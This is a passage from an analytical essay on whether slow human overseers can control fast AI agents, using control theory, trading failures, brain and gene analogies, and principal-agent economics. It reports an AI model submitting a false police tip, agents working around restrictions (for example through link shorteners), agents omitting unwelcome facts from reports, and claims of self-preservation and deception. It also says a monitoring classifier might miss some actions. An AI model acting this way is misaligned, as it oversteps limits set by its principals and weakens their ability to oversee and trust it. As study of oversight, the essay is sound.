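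The outer controller can compensate for the fault in the jacket's thermometer because it has its own thermometer in the mixture. When that thermometer shows the mixture is too warm, the controller lowers the setpoint. A slow controller can therefore compensate for a steady error in a fast one if it measures the result independently. The shop owner does this when she buys something from her own shop to see whether the checkout works. If she only reads the agent's summary, she has no independent check on the agent.

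Cascades can have more than two levels, and Anthropic has tried one with AI systems at two of them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how Claude, the company's model, ran a small office shop. In the first month Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, didn't recognise that staff were exploiting its prices, and lost money. Months later Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models, better tools and a second AI agent as "CEO", and the shop did much better in the company's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The improvement can't be credited to the supervising agent alone, because the models and tools had also changed. The later losses suggest a limit to the method, because a supervisor adds little if whatever misleads the worker also misleads the supervisor.

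Cascade control also changes the sum in the data-rate theorem, because a person in charge of a thousand agents has to supply bits only for the errors that the agents don't correct themselves. If the agents catch nearly all of their own mistakes, 10 bits per second may be ample. But the person must correct any kind of mistake that the agents can't detect, and can do so only at human speed.

### Knight Capital's missing measurement

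Trading firms faced this problem before AI agents existed, because they had already handed the inner loop to software. The clearest record of such a loop failing is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its automated router split large "parent" orders into small "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges.

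In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly, and the eighth started Power Peg.

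Power Peg once had a counter that stopped it when a parent order was full. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. The eighth server therefore kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were full but didn't pass this on to the router, so in cascade control terms the inner loop had lost its feedback.

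The router turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, resulting in about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or some 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Knight's staff received the information in time. Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, Knight's system sent 97 automatic emails naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff did not generally read them. A person could have read the key words in about a second, and the staff had nearly an hour and a half to do so.

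After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the account to anything that could block orders, so the limit was not enforced. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

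They then tried to correct the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because those servers also fell back on Power Peg. A correction based on a wrong diagnosis can increase the error.

Disconnecting the router would have needed no diagnosis. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved, and its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight did automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they exceeded their loss limits. In October 2011, a trading desk had accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could go wrong in a similar way.

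This case partly supports both hypotheses about slow people and fast machines. The failure began with poor tracking, as the hypothesis that slowness is harmless would predict, but speed determined how much damage it did. A clerk who kept refilling the same 212 orders by telephone would have got through a few dozen trades before somebody asked questions. The SEC likewise wrote that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Speed would do no harm if tracking were perfect, but tracking never quite is, and speed multiplies the harm from whatever fault remains.

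### A five-second pause

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), the official report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, traced part of the fall to one firm that was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to a passage of the report quoted by Mother Jones (2010), the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, by 2:45 p.m.

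According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the contracts trade, the firm gave the algorithm a setpoint of 9% of the market's trading volume. The setpoint was based on volume, not price, so when alarmed traders began buying and selling faster, the algorithm had to sell faster too. Unlike Knight's router, it seems to have tracked its setpoint well, but the setpoint was a bad one for a falling market.

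CME Group disputed that this seller was to blame. It calculated that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and did more than half of its selling while prices were rising again. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and a large customer, but its figures are specific and make it hard to treat the seller's algorithm as the whole cause.

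The part relevant to slow controllers came at 2:45:28 p.m., when CME's computers detected that the next trades could set off a cascade of automatic sales and stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade. The pause began exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day. According to the official report, selling pressure eased, buying interest increased, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33.

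The regulators' slides from that May, published by the SEC (2010), show the rebound starting with this pause, and CME Group credits the pause with bringing in the orders that led to the rally. They are probably right, but this is a single case. The mechanism triggers when prices are falling steeply, which is also when a bottom may be near, and we can't know what would have happened that afternoon without it. The pause applied only to the futures. CME Group urged regulators to require similar pauses across the share markets and to eliminate the placeholder quotes at which shares could trade for a penny.

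Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, but a person could take in only about 50 bits in that time. A machine halted the market within the second, without waiting for an official to study it, by applying rules people had set months or years earlier for what should trigger a halt and how long it should last. A slow person can therefore stop a fast process quickly by choosing the trigger in advance. Knight's $2 million limit would have worked the same way if Knight had connected it to the router.

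The five-second pause worked because waiting was safe. Traders lost little, and their orders were still there afterwards. An aircraft's autopilot can't pause as safely, and neither can an agent halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another.

### Acts that nobody can take back

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely wrote that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, which has the fullest timeline, reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called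 the delay "unacceptable".

The tip did little harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the police found it marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody had forwarded it to detectives. The police didn't explain why it was marked as spam, so it is hard to know whether a better-written tip would have got through. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says this and several other cases, some involving federal, state and local government websites, had "minimal real-world impact".

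The tip was slow by a trading firm's standards. It was one short form that a person could have read in ten seconds at any time that summer, but nobody knew there was anything to read. Anthropic could presumably have switched off the test at any moment between July and September, but that would not have helped with this tip, because the model had finished sending it within seconds. Rolling back would not have worked either, because wiping the model's session and restoring Anthropic's own computers to their state on 17 July would have left the message on the police's server.

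A kill switch prevents only what the machine has not yet done. Rollback repairs only what the machine's operator controls, and only if someone kept a copy. Neither can unsend an email, make a payee return a payment or make a stranger forget a secret. To stop such acts, a person has to intervene between the agent's decision and the act itself, which is usually a fraction of a second.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to stop an advanced model in the middle of a task. He compared such models to powerful insiders, who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's influence (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). This is a sensible minimum, and Knight would have lost much less money if it had met it. But someone has to know when to stop the model, and *From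 Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls it an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". The paper reviews research on AI agents up to August 2026. It found much better evidence that agents can take more kinds of action than evidence that people or software can verify those actions and recover from the bad ones. When researchers tested recovery at all, they often used environments they could simply reset.

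The European Union's AI Act also relies on a stop button, requiring that the people overseeing AI systems it classes as high-risk be able to halt them in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues judge that the Act's oversight rules suit agents badly, since people deploy agents to work without much supervision. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk obligations to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

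A better approach is to vary the human's role with the risk and reversibility of each action. AI companies, government institutes and academics agreed on this in Singapore in May 2026, and they included interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents. Under this approach, the shop owner's system could read logs and rewrite queries without her approval, since she can reverse those steps in a minute, but it would need her approval to delete a table or email a customer. She might have to decide on two or three steps out of several hundred. The number has to stay small because people who approve actions all day get tired and stop reading them.

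People can also make an irreversible act reversible. If the system had copied the table before deleting it, the deletion would have been as easy to undo as the new query. A delay on outgoing email gives the sender a few minutes to cancel. These measures take little effort, and they help even with mistakes nobody foresaw, for the same reason that a full backup avoids the limit set by Ashby's law.

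The harder part is deciding in advance which acts need permission. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. According to The Pulse of NH, the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The five prohibitions covered only a small part of what a random web page might prompt a visitor to do. An instruction to read pages and submit nothing would have covered far more cases in fewer words, but it would have made the test much less interesting.

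Automatic checks can fill some of the gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into kinds, which looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts by a model to probe or escape from its test environment. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like the exchange's five-second pause, it stops the process automatically and leaves people to work out why. Both react only to what their designers thought of. The classifier might miss a model that has permission to visit web pages and fills in a form on one of them, because that is not obviously an escape attempt.

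Once a company discovers such an act, the people affected may hear of it sooner. On the day Anthropic published its report, Trump administration officials said that AI companies must now notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. In Philadelphia, this requirement could have shortened only the nine days from 28 September to 7 October, because Anthropic did not know about the tip during the preceding 72 days.

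### Where the linear model stops

In the data-rate theorem, errors grow by a fixed factor. A falling broom, for example, falls the same way no matter who is watching it or what they are about to do. The theorem also assumes that a correction affects the system as the controller intended. Both assumptions become doubtful when the system pursues goals.

Most of the behaviour in Anthropic's October report falls under what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction that prevents it from completing a task instead of stopping. In one group of cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for fetching web pages. An inner loop is meant to overcome obstacles, as a good controller does when it opens a valve further because steam pressure has fallen. But an agent may treat a limit that its principal set on purpose as another obstacle to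 overcome. The better it is at reaching the stated goal, the more effectively it will then cancel out corrections that the principal expressed as restrictions, and sending such corrections more often won't solve that.

Agents also write much of what people read about their work, and unlike a thermometer, an agent can choose what to report. It might mention the faster checkout and leave out the deleted table. The theorem's minimum applies only if whoever encodes the message uses every bit for what the controller most needs to know. If an agent's summaries leave out what would lead the owner to object, whether by design or because its training rewarded pleasing reports, she may receive all 10 bits per second and still learn nothing about the error.

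An agent's goals can also work in the person's favour. Unlike a falling broom, an agent can recognise that it is about to do something irreversible, stop, and wait for its owner to return. Her delay then slows the work but does no damage, however fast the agent is. The linear limits are too pessimistic for an agent that does this reliably and too optimistic for one that works around restrictions, and the same model may do either at different times. Anthropic said that it was changing its training to make the misbehaviour less likely, which amounts to improving the inner loop because the outer one can't be quick enough.

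An agent trying to finish its task could in principle treat Nadella's stop command as an obstacle, as it could any other restriction. Nobody reported this happening in the Philadelphia case. The police said Anthropic had told them it stopped the testing process after discovering the tip.

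## Do brains and genes show a slower system directing a faster one?

Unlike brooms and steam valves, animals have goals, and those goals come from something simpler or slower than the animal itself. Musk's example is the limbic system, which he thinks sets the goals that a more intelligent cortex pursues. Genes are more like a slow human, because natural selection takes at least a generation to respond to anything an animal does.

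### How a simple part of the brain could steer a clever one

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain to learn how to make brain-like AI safe, has a detailed theory that resembles Musk's picture. He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts life producing useless output and becomes useful through learning. The rest is mainly the hypothalamus, a small structure that regulates hunger, thirst and hormones, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Byrnes calls these the steering subsystem. Genes largely fix their circuits in advance, and the circuits send reward signals that train the rest of the brain over a lifetime. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes the same division, between rules that evolution "hand-coded" and a cortex that could learn to drive a car or produce language.

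On this account, squirrels and people have roughly similar learning machinery but different rewards. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, and a person's might reward gaining social status.

The hypothalamus does not represent exam grades, debts or soy sauce, yet it has to influence plans that involve them. Byrnes proposes that learned circuits forecast which innate signals would follow from a thought. If someone thinks of walking to the bakery, the forecasts might include a sweet taste or sore feet. The steering subsystem combines these few forecasts with what it registers directly, such as hunger or pain, and scores the thought. A high-scoring thought persists and starts to move the legs, while a low-scoring one is replaced by another. When the person bites into a bun, the taste shows whether the forecast was right, and the circuit that made the forecast adjusts.

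The simple part can therefore work from a summary of the plan without understanding the plan itself. It can correct the summary because it receives signals from taste buds and pain nerves independently of the cortex. It also has its own visual processing. A mouse's brainstem can detect a dark shape expanding overhead, like that of a diving bird, and make the mouse run without help from the cortex.

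An experiment on rats shows how abruptly such steering can change behaviour. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) taught rats that a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea would follow when a metal lever came out of the wall, and the rats learned to back away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to put the rats in a state of severe salt shortage. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted the salty water while short of salt. They had learned nothing new about the lever, so the hardwired response to the shortage had presumably changed how they used what they already knew.

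Maps of the cell types in whole brains also fit the theory. The hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of types, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. One would expect this if the steering part consists of many special-purpose circuits and the learning part repeats a few designs. But the maps would fit other theories too, and Byrnes presents much of his account as his own belief, not as the consensus of neuroscientists.

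### What the layered brain gets wrong

Musk's version, with one brain layer on top of another, resembles a theory the neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed in the 1960s. MacLean thought evolution had stacked a mammal's emotional brain on a reptile's brain and then added the reasoning cortex. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, 2020) points out that neurobiologists discredited this picture long ago, although introductory psychology textbooks still teach it. One problem is that the basal ganglia, which MacLean assigned to the reptile brain, already existed in the earliest jawed fish (*Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, Scientific American).

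Byrnes rejects the three-layer theory too, and his own division of the brain doesn't need it, but Musk's analogy is weaker without it. Byrnes counts two of the limbic system's best-known structures, the amygdala and the hippocampus, among the parts that learn, so the limbic system is not the part that steers. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple forms of all the brain's main parts, and these developed together, rather than a thinking layer being added to a complete emotional brain. The brain's evolution is therefore no precedent for fitting a new layer onto a finished brain, which is what Musk proposes.

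The brain offers a precedent for one part growing much larger while another part continues to direct it. The region that contains the cortex makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's. If Byrnes is right, hardwired rewards still steer all three animals.

People sometimes defy their drives, which is hard to explain if the cortex only works out how to satisfy them. Dieters turn down food when they are hungry, and priests and nuns take vows of celibacy. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners died on hunger strike.

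Byrnes answers that the hunger striker's longing for freedom also grew out of innate drives, such as those behind loyalty and a sense of justice. In his view, every motive traces back to the steering subsystem, and it is a mistake to picture reason fighting instinct. This is a plausible account of where motives come from, but it makes the theory very hard to test against behaviour, since eating and starving would both count as steering. It also changes what steering means, because innate rewards may have produced the striker's political commitment years earlier and still be unable to stop him from starving himself for it.

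Drives often win in the end, though, because a simple controller can partly make up for its lack of intelligence by persisting. Most people who lose weight by dieting regain much of it within a few years, because hunger returns every day and they have to resist it each time.

Byrnes's account is fair evidence that a simpler system can direct a cleverer one, but it doesn't show that a slower system can direct a faster one. The simple parts of the brain are often the quick ones, and the mouse is already running before it could have deliberated about the bird. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a delay of about 10 milliseconds for the brainstem reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves, and about 100 milliseconds for eye movements that depend on the visual cortex. The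 owner of the online shop is also far slower than her AI system, and the limbic system provides no evidence about whether she can direct it despite that difference.

### Genes as slow controllers

Genes are slower than the brains they build. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins explained their situation with *A for Andromeda*, a science-fiction story by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot. In Dawkins's retelling, a civilisation 200 light-years away wants to influence other worlds. Each reply would take 400 years to come back, so it broadcasts instructions for building and programming a computer. People on Earth receive the instructions and build the computer, which comes close to ruling the world before the hero destroys it.

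The Andromedans could not control what the computer did from moment to moment or even find out that it existed. They had to put all their instructions into the program beforehand, and the program had to work on planets they knew nothing about. Dawkins argued that genes are in the same position. A gene acts by controlling which proteins a cell makes, and building an embryo that way takes months. An animal has a fraction of a second to react to an owl. Because genes can't intervene at that speed, they can affect behaviour only by building a fast executive, the brain, and equipping it in advance. (Genes want nothing, of course. Biologists use words like "interest" and "goal" as shorthand for whatever leads to more copies of a gene.)

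Genes can't equip a brain with a rule for every situation. Dawkins described a method that needs fewer rules, which is to make certain things rewarding, such as a sweet taste or an orgasm, and let the animal learn how to get them. This also lets the animal cope with surroundings its ancestors never met. But the method relies on sweet things being nourishing and sex leading to offspring. Dawkins noted that it doesn't account for saccharin, or for the harm of eating too much sugar where sugar is plentiful.

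Richard Dawkins thought that, as brains evolved, they took over more and more decisions from genes. He thought the trend pointed towards genes giving the brain a single instruction, "do whatever you think best to keep us alive", but that no species had got that far.

The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich took the argument further in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), which uses Dawkins's word "vehicle" for the body and brain that carry the genes. According to Blackmore's review of the book, Stanovich describes genes as keeping organisms on a leash. A bacterium's leash is short, since its genes may specify exactly what it does in given circumstances. Animals that live longer and face more complicated situations need a long leash, with general goals and a flexible intelligence for pursuing them. Stanovich compares the short leash to a driver sitting in her car and the long one to a robot on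 Mars. Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for engineers to steer the robot move by move, so they have to give it goals and let it carry out the mission itself.

A flexible executive system with general goals can reach them in ways that don't benefit its maker. Stanovich argues that people, as vehicles for their genes, have interests separate from those of the genes and are the only vehicles ever to have contemplated rebelling. One of his examples of putting the person's interests ahead of the genes' is trying to eat less fat and sugar.

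### Contraception as a test

Contraception is a better test than dieting, because eating less may help a person's genes as well as the person. Prospect's *What drives the human* gives Stanovich's reasoning that genes that made sex pleasurable spread because sex led to children, and that people who use contraception keep the pleasure but avoid having children. The psychologist Steven Pinker, writing in Discover, added the examples of adoption and vows of celibacy, and concluded that much human behaviour is "a recipe for genetic suicide".

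One could reply that human genes have still spread very successfully. About a billion people were alive in 1800, and the population passed eight billion in 2022. On this view, fast brains can pursue goals other than reproduction without doing much harm to the spread of the slower-changing genes that built them.

The reply has some force. People pursuing their own ends invented sewers, vaccines and fertiliser, and human genes now exist in far more copies than they would if people had only followed instinct. But most of that growth came from children surviving, so it shows what happens when something parents want also spreads their genes. When the two conflict, people have mostly done what they wanted. By United Nations estimates, women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s and now have little more than two, with fewer than one in South Korea.

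Stanovich defines a gene's success as an increase in its share among competing genes, so a head count is also the wrong measure. A variant that makes its carriers keener on having children will gain share even if the population shrinks, so natural selection is still correcting the executive, but with a long delay. If one person in a hundred carried a variant that gave its carriers 10% more children than everyone else, it would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to reach half the population. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, fewer than three generations ago.

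The brain is born with a reward for sex instead of children, which worked well enough for as long as sex usually led to children. Brains changed that within a few decades, while genes need centuries to revise a reward. Supporters of the view that slowness is harmless could correctly say that the brain still pursues the reward it was born with, and that the fault lies in the setpoint. But a faster system can make a goal bad that was good enough when the slower system set it, and the goal stays bad for longer if the slower system takes longer to revise it.

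### Slow planning and fast reflexes

A mountain biker's nervous system combines slow and fast control without any such conflict. The rider sees a bend coming and plans a path, while reflexes deal with bumps that nobody could see in time. Nakahira and colleagues used a steering game to study how well the two work together. Four people watched a winding trail scroll down a screen and turned a wheel to stay on it. In one condition, the trail was straight and a motor gave the wheel half-second pushes that acted as bumps. In another, the trail swung left and right at unpredictable moments, without bumps. A third condition included both the bumps and the turns.

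Players' errors in the combined condition were roughly the sum of their errors from bumps alone and from bends alone, and the difference between the combined error and that sum was not significant. If planning and reflexes had interfered with each other, the combined errors should have been larger. The sum tracked the combined error less closely from moment to moment, with a correlation of 0.57. With only four players, the test could easily have missed a modest amount of interference, but they plainly managed both jobs at once.

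The researchers also derived a lower limit on the error of a single control loop:

worst error ≥ max(0, *T*) + 1 ÷ (2ᴿ − 1)

Here *T* is the loop's delay minus the warning it gets, in time steps, and *R* is the number of bits it handles per step. The error is measured in multiples of the largest disturbance that can arrive in one step. If a loop gets its information two steps too late, the error can reach at least 2, however many bits it handles. If the warning is as long as the delay, the first term is zero and only the bits matter. The largest error is then 1 with one bit per step, 1/7 with three bits, and less than 1/100 with seven. In a second experiment, the researchers added delays to the game and made the steering coarser, and the combined error was also roughly the sum of the errors from each.

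The reflex layer of control has to react quickly to bumps that arrive without warning, even if its response is crude, while the planning layer can take its time and be precise because the rider sees bends in advance. If the rider can see far enough ahead, the planner's delay drops out of the formula for the two layers together.

Nerves seem to have evolved to suit the two jobs. The nerve that carries head movements from the inner ear has about 20,000 thick, fast fibres, and the optic nerve has about a million thin, slower ones. Readers can notice the difference by shaking their head while looking at a still hand, then keeping their head still and waving the hand. The waving hand blurs at one or two movements a second, but the still hand blurs only when the head shakes more than about 20 times a second.

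A slower process also supervises the fast reflex. New glasses change how far the eyes have to turn to cancel a head movement. The image then slips across the retina when the head moves, and over time the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, uses that slip to readjust the reflex. This is a biological version of cascade control, with the slip as an independent measurement of the result.

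Practice shifts work from the slow layer to the fast one. Someone learning to throw overarm thinks about when to let go of the ball, while a skilled thrower leaves the timing to quick adjustments of finger force. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) describes the immune system as layered too, so layering is not limited to movement.

Nakahira and colleagues acknowledge that their players sat still in a chair, so bumps never shook their view of the trail. On a real descent, bumps may blur the rider's vision, and the errors may no longer simply add. Someone using AI agents could face the same problem if the agents' mistakes also got into the reports she uses to plan.

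This is the most encouraging biological evidence for a slow human, because it shows that a planner's delay can do no harm, provided the planner sees the bend before reaching it. The shop owner gets that kind of warning if her system shows her a plan that includes deleting a table and then follows the plan, but not if it adds the deletion while she is at lunch.

### What a purchased AI layer would have

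The three biological cases differ in ways that matter for the shop owner:

| Directing part | Directed part | Does the directed part learn goals of its own? | How long has the first shaped the second? | Do they share one body and one fate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual planning | Reflexes | No | A lifetime of practice | Yes |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | Cortex | Yes | A lifetime of rewards | Yes |
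| Genes | Brain | Yes | Hundreds of millions of years | One body, but copies of the genes can outlive it |
| Shop owner | Purchased AI system | Yes, in training | Weeks or months of instructions | No |

Shaping a faster system over a long time does not seem to be enough to keep directing it. Genes have had by far the longest time to shape the brain, and people still use contraception. That shaping fitted the brain well to past conditions but gave genes no protection against new ones.

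It matters more whether the fast part learns goals of its own and whether it can do well while the slow director does badly. A reflex has no goal that could compete with the rider's plan. The cortex does learn goals, but it dies with the hypothalamus if the body starves, so their interests seldom conflict, and hunger strikes to the death are rare. Contraception is common because a person can live a long and happy life without passing on any genes. Three cases can't prove which difference is responsible, but they suggest that a slow director is in most danger when both conditions hold.

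A purchased AI system would fail on both counts. It learns any goals it has during training, and the company that sells it does the training. Anthropic found that Claude tends to work around restrictions, which looks like a learned goal of finishing the task. The company also doesn't know how to install exactly the goal a customer would want. Byrnes says that nobody has worked out how to write a reward that produces a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants. A reward for a rising bank balance is easy to write, and he expects it to work until the system is clever enough to borrow money or break into the bank's website.

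The system wouldn't share the owner's fate either. If her shop goes bankrupt, the model will keep working for the AI company's other customers, and the company will lose one subscription. A brain implant wouldn't change this, because the model would still run in a data centre.

A human directing an AI system has some advantages over genes. Developers can test a model before they release it and retrain it within months, whereas natural selection might need 1,200 years. The human can also say what she wants, and an AI system can understand an instruction such as "don't delete anything without asking me". For most of evolution, no brain could have understood an instruction to have as many descendants as possible, so selection had to work through desires for sweet food and sex. However, understanding a goal doesn't guarantee pursuing it, since people who have read Dawkins still use contraception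 even though they understand that natural selection shaped them to reproduce.

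## What does the economics of delegation predict when the principal is the weaker party?

An employee can understand an instruction and still do something else. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and they have spent half a century studying how much the principal loses from it and how she can reduce the loss. In most of their models the agent knows more than the principal, as the shop owner's AI system knows more than she does about why the checkout page was slow. They have written much less about principals who are also slower and less able than their agents.

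### Hidden information and hidden action

A driver who leaves a noisy car at a garage has two problems. The mechanic says the brakes need new discs, but only he has seen the old ones. Economists call this hidden information. He charges her for fitting new discs, but she was at work and can't tell whether he fitted them or just cleaned the old ones, which economists call hidden action. If she could see everything he saw and did, she could agree to pay only for necessary work he had really done, and it wouldn't matter much whether he cared about her brakes.

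*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that missing information can cause harm even when both sides want the same thing. The shop owner's system might share her aims completely and still delete a table she needs for her tax return, because only she knows what the table is for.

In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the cost of delegation into three parts. The driver can pay another mechanic to inspect the work (monitoring), the garage can offer a guarantee (bonding), and some bad repairs will get through anyway (residual loss). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies these categories to AI agents. If a principal lets an agent take more kinds of action, she spends less time on review, but more can go wrong.

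People disagree about whether AI agents have interests of their own. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), most present agents arguably have no hidden agenda. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites evidence that some agents acquire goals such as self-preservation and are willing to deceive people. Much of the economic theory of delegation applies either way, because it requires only that the agent's choices differ consistently from those the principal would make. For example, *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) does not assume that agents intend anything, but it describes personal AI agents that recommend higher prices to users they infer to be wealthy, even when those users ask them not to.

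### Who really decides

The shop owner can overrule her system, but she rarely knows enough to see a reason to. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modeled this situation by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and tends to go to whoever has the information.

In their model, a principal and an agent have to choose one of several projects, which look identical until somebody investigates them. One project is best for the principal and would bring her a benefit *B*, and one is best for the agent. Some projects are so bad that nobody would choose blindly. When the principal investigates, she learns everything about the projects with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns everything with probability *e*.

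If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project. If only the agent is informed, it recommends its own favourite, and she approves because her only alternatives are to guess or do nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The agent therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the principal is informed and *e* is the probability that the agent is.

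How much that costs the principal depends on congruence, the probability that the option the agent prefers is also the one she would choose if informed. Before she subtracts the cost of her own investigating, her expected benefit is

*B* × [*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × congruence]

Suppose the shop owner has time to understand nine decisions a day, and her system understands any given decision with probability 0.95. With ten decisions a day, *E* is 0.9. As she delegates more work, *E* falls:

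| Decisions a day | *E* | Share the system decides | Her benefit per decision at congruence 0.9 | At congruence 0.5 | At congruence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.99 *B* | 0.95 *B* | 0.91 *B* |
| 18 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.93 *B* | 0.74 *B* | 0.55 *B* |
| 180 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.86 *B* | 0.50 *B* | 0.14 *B* |

At ten decisions a day, the system settles about one, and even a badly matched system does the principal little harm. At 180, it settles about 162, although she still has the right to overrule every one. Her slowness therefore gives the system real authority. With perfect congruence, her benefit per decision would fall only from 0.995 *B* to 0.95 *B* between those two workloads, but with congruence of 0.1 she would lose most of it.

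She may still be right to delegate that much. At congruence 0.9, she gains about 155 *B* a day from 180 decisions, compared with less than 10 *B* from ten. About 16 of the 180 differ from what she would have wanted, but in this model a wrong choice gives her no benefit and does her no harm.

That assumption is too optimistic for a system that can delete tables. If a wrong choice loses her an amount *L*, she gains by approving a proposal she hasn't understood only when congruence is greater than *L* ÷ (*B* + *L*). Congruence just over 0.5 is enough when the loss from a mistake equals the gain from a success, but she needs more than 0.99 when the loss is 99 times the gain. Aghion and Tirole note a similar exception, in which a principal who fears a loss approves only after seeing evidence that rules out the harmful project.

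Their equations also show why a sensible person reads less as her agent improves. Understanding a decision herself is worth (1 − *e* × congruence) × *B* to her. At congruence 0.9, that is 0.55 *B* with an agent that understands half its decisions and 0.145 *B* with one that understands 95% of them. Her attention is then worth about a quarter as much per decision, so she will probably use it elsewhere. But she has to know the congruence to make this calculation. Aghion and Tirole assume that she does, whereas someone with a new AI system learns it mainly by checking the system's work, which she would do less of if she followed the calculation.

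Time pressure has the same effect. In a version of the model where the product becomes obsolete, the principal loses income while she investigates, so she investigates less when the product's life is short. If congruence is high enough, she approves without investigating. Here the slow human lets the AI go ahead because she would lose too much income by waiting for her own judgement, whereas Musk expected the AI to go ahead without her.

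Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate has more reason to investigate when he expects his boss to be too busy to overrule him. The best-run firm in their model therefore always keeps its managers somewhat overloaded. Overloading the human probably doesn't have this benefit with AI systems, since a software agent presumably works just as hard whether or not anyone will read the result.

They also considered an arrangement in which the agent starts without permission and the principal can stop the project later, at some loss to herself. She then intervenes only when the mismatch would hurt her more than stopping would. Most people who use AI agents already work roughly this way, and it suits them as long as stopping is easy. But a sent email or a table deleted without a backup is so hard to reverse that the agent in practice has full authority over such actions.

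### Limits set in advance

Reviewing every proposal uses up the owner's attention and can also make the proposals less informative. Suppose her system buys advertising. The right weekly amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and only the system has the information to determine it. Because its training rewarded sales, the system always aims to spend $100 more than she would. If she cuts each proposal by $100, the system can propose $200 too much, and she can then cut by $200.

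*Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) builds on Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's proof that this kind of exchange can convey only rough information. In the advertising example, the system can credibly tell her only whether the right amount is above or below $300, so she spends $650 or $150, the middle of each range.

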